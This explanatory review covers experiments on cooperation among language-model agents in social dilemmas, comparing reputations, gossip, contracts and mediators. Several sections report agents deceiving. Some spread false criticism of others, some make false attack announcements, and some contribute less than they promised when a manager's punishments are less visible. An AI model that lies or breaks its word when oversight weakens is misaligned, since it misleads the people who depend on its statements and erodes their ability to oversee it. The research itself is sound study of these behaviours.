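The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. Every prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's own total points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns without seeing whether the first invested.

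In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whereas in the running game it raises the partner's by 5.

When the models played a game only once, the newer ones nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

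The researchers then added one arrangement at a time. Models played repeatedly, either with the same partners or with new ones drawn at random each round. With changing partners, a model saw either just its partners' recent play or also the recent play of their earlier partners. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and models saw only the last three rounds. (To reduce the role of luck, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight.)

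Under the other two arrangements, the models proposed mediators or contracts, voted on them, and then played once. A mediator follows a published rule and chooses an action for every player who delegates to it. A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

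| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Same partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, their past shown | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| The same, plus their earlier partners' past | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
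| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

On average, showing models a new partner's past raised their payoffs about half as much as keeping the same partner did. In the traveler's dilemma, showing the past did not raise payoffs.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful models gradually replaced the others. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 or more with mediators, contracts and fixed partners. The method requires data on how each model does against each fixed set of opponents, so they could not apply it when partners changed. It is therefore still unknown whether selection would also make reputations work better.

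### What the theory allowed

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish agents can cooperate fully in equilibrium under all of these arrangements. In their prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1, but its partners can see the defection for the next three rounds. If they defect in response, the defector loses 1 each time. Weighted by the chance that each round takes place, the loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 1.95, almost twice the gain.

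As with the folk theorem, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. The proof is also weaker when agents see less of the record. If they can see complete histories, including those of earlier partners, punishing a cheat can be worthwhile for the punisher. If they see only their partners' own histories, or only the last three rounds, the proof shows only that nobody gains by being the first to defect. The punisher might still do better by not punishing. This weakness cannot explain why agents did worse with changing partners than with fixed ones, because the three-round limit applied to both.

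### Why more information did not help

With changing partners, the models punished bad records but did not reward good ones. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A model therefore had little to gain from a good record, and each defection tended to provoke more defections, as under image scoring.

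Many models had bad records from the start in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the first round of these games, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected or undercut its partners at least half the time. Cooperating with such partners could lower a model's score. In the public goods game with the longer histories, the reasoning version of Gemini averaged 0.947 points per round, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. A player can fall below 1 only by contributing when nobody else does. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.151 in the same game.

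The longer histories could have helped only if the models used them to tell justified punishment from cheating. Where defection is common, a longer history probably contains more defections and so gives a suspicious model more reason to defect. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may also handle long histories badly.

The evidence that extra information did harm is thin. Payoffs were lower with it in all four games, but the trust game accounts for nearly two-thirds of the average difference. When the researchers repeated the prisoner's dilemma with other settings, the order was reversed in two of the five:

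| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Partners' past only | Plus their earlier partners' past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

When models saw only their partners' own past actions, they earned lower payoffs when another round was more likely. One would expect the opposite from agents that cooperate to protect their future.

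### What the models gave as their reasons

The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 categories, applying more than one to a decision where needed. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies appeared in the reasoning for 58% of decisions with changing partners, far more often than under any other arrangement. Reciprocity appeared occasionally when partners stayed the same, but not when they changed.

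These labels are weak evidence about causes, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice, and because GPT-5.2 was itself one of the models tested. Still, the uncertainty fits with the success of contracts and mediators, which reduce the need to guess what a partner will do.

If a contract in the running game makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector gets 4 instead of 6, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does, since it earns 5 instead of 4 if the partner cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. A well-designed mediator removes the risk differently, by cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

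The models were good at designing such contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediators did worse than contracts. Unlike a reputation record, which others only have to read, both contracts and mediators need somebody to enforce them.

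### Gossip that carries a judgement

Reputation worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Its agents took turns giving and receiving help, and no two met twice. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones. The agents were prompted to maximise their own long-term payoff, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Model | Help without gossip | Help with gossip |
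|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| *Chat models* | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, in which each agent had only about four chances to help. The lower percentages are imprecise, with a standard error of 24 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 22 for Gemini.

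The reasoning models responded to incentives much as theory predicts. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip, while some chat models kept helping. The reasoning models helped more when the discount factor was higher. When they saw a refusal, they usually criticised the donor, whereas chat models mostly posted neutral comments.

When the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, the agents helped much less unless they were also told what the digits meant. Even with that explanation, several models helped less than they did with full messages. The models in *CoopEval* may have had a similar difficulty, since they received lists of actions without anyone's judgement of them.

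Gossip is only one of several differences between the two studies. *CoopEval* also mixed different models, gave the future less weight and mostly used games in which all players act at once. Because of these other differences, we cannot tell from the results how much of the gap is due to gossip.

In one test of gossip, two agents never helped anybody, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. Honest agents still earned more than these two with most models. Similar slander had helped the Fooles in Vanderschraaf's simulations, where the Humeans believed whatever their partners told them. The language models could compare messages with their own experience and discount those that did not fit.

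### Reading a stranger's score and protecting one's own

A reputation can affect how others treat an agent, and it can also make the agent behave better to protect that reputation. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects separately in five small open models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters, of which three were reasoning models and two were ordinary instruction-following models. Each model played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with strangers who had a public score between −5 and 5. The researchers told the model either that future opponents would see its choice or that the choice was anonymous.

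| | Reasoning models | Instruction-following models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring strangers, compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |

The models responded strongly to scores, but this does not show that they were protecting their own interests, because a selfish agent should defect in an anonymous single round whatever the score. Publicity had a much smaller effect than scores did, and its effect is a better measure of whether a bad record deters a model.

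Jung and colleagues also created societies in which agents could not build reputations. Five copies of a model played in pairs, in matches of ten rounds. An agent could see its partner's moves in the current match and the society's total numbers of past cooperations and defections. It could not see who had made those past moves, so an agent that defected in one match carried no record of it into the next.

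In some societies, the researchers instructed two of the five agents to cooperate persistently and resist retaliating. The other three then cooperated more often if they were reasoning models, but less often overall if they were instruction-following models. The improvement among reasoning models must have come from better experiences within matches or from the better totals, because it cannot have come from individual reputations.

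Part of the problem seems to have been short-sightedness. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often calculated the payoff from only a single round. The researchers added a sentence reminding the models that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total. In separate games against fixed strategies, this widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones from 53 to 80 points. In the anonymous societies, the reminder made cooperation more stable among reasoning models but had little effect on instruction-following models.

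### A reputation for keeping one's word

A record can also track something other than cooperation. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 GPT-5 mini agents in a network where they built industry and armies and could attack their neighbours. Both industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The prompts included the false claim that green production could restore the biosphere.

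Agents could announce their next attack, truthfully or not. In some versions, they also saw how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

| | No record of truthfulness | Record shown |
|---|---|---|
| Biosphere left, no explicit permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Biosphere left, explicit permission to lie | 46% | 61% |
| Runs ending in extinction | 13% | 0% |

The record barely changed the number of attacks, which stayed above 300 per run. It measured only honesty, so an agent that announced an attack and carried it out kept a perfect score. The results suggest that reliable announcements can help agents avoid a shared disaster even while they keep fighting. The agents had false beliefs about the biosphere, so the figures may not apply to agents that understand their situation.

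### When others cannot see the punishment

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied oversight within a group. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each received 20 tokens per round, and any tokens they contributed to the shared pool grew by 60%. A manager could see each agent's contribution and spend tokens to punish or reward, while the workers saw only the total. The agents were prompted to maximise their own earnings.

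Without a manager or any communication, groups of Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of cases and groups of Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok contributed every time. Qwen contributed in 56–76% of cases, but often gave much less than it had promised. In groups that could talk freely, peers could partly replace a manager. One Qwen among four copies of Claude hardly reduced cooperation, but in unmanaged groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions fell towards zero.

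The researchers then varied who could see the manager's punishments. The table shows how often agents contributed much less or more than they had announced.

| Model | Everyone sees punishments | Only the target sees them | Target does not learn who punished it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |

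GPT-4o's rate rose from 0% to 2.4% when punishment was anonymous, while Qwen's stayed at about 21%. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that transparency keeps most models honest. But the differences are small, each condition had only about five runs, and the researchers did not estimate how much the rates vary by chance.

The experiment reduced oversight only by preventing workers from seeing what happened to another worker that broke its word. The manager still saw every contribution, so such a worker was as likely to be detected as before. Any increase in deception therefore shows the effect of making punishment less visible, not what the models would do if they expected to go unnoticed.

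### The same model can look selfish or cooperative

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in the single public goods game in *CoopEval*, but in the study by Seyedin and colleagues it contributed 100% of the time, even without a manager or communication. Both teams had told it to maximise its own payoff.

The results differ partly because Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation. Claude gave 10 of its 20 tokens on average, which would be 0.5 on the *CoopEval* scale. It also played 20 rounds with copies of itself, so it had more reason to expect cooperation in return.

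Reasoning ability doesn't have a consistent effect either. The reasoning models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* never helped without gossip. But the small reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested cooperated 60% of the time when they had no information about a stranger's reputation, compared with 20% for the instruction-following models.

All four games in *CoopEval* are textbook examples. Tewolde and colleagues gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1, but a model could still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. The models did best in that game, and the researchers suspect this may be because it is simple or appears often in training data. They ran each combination of models three times, so they rely on averages over more than 50,000 decisions rather than on results for any single pairing.

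Newer models have replaced many of those tested, and it is hard to predict how they would respond to reputations. With mediators, GPT-4o earned only 0.24 on average, while Claude and both versions of Gemini earned more than 0.85. When partners changed and models could see only the partners' own past, GPT-4o earned 0.34, about the same as GPT-5.2 and more than either version of Gemini. Some of these payoffs may have come from exploiting others, but they are no evidence that the newer models handled reputations better.
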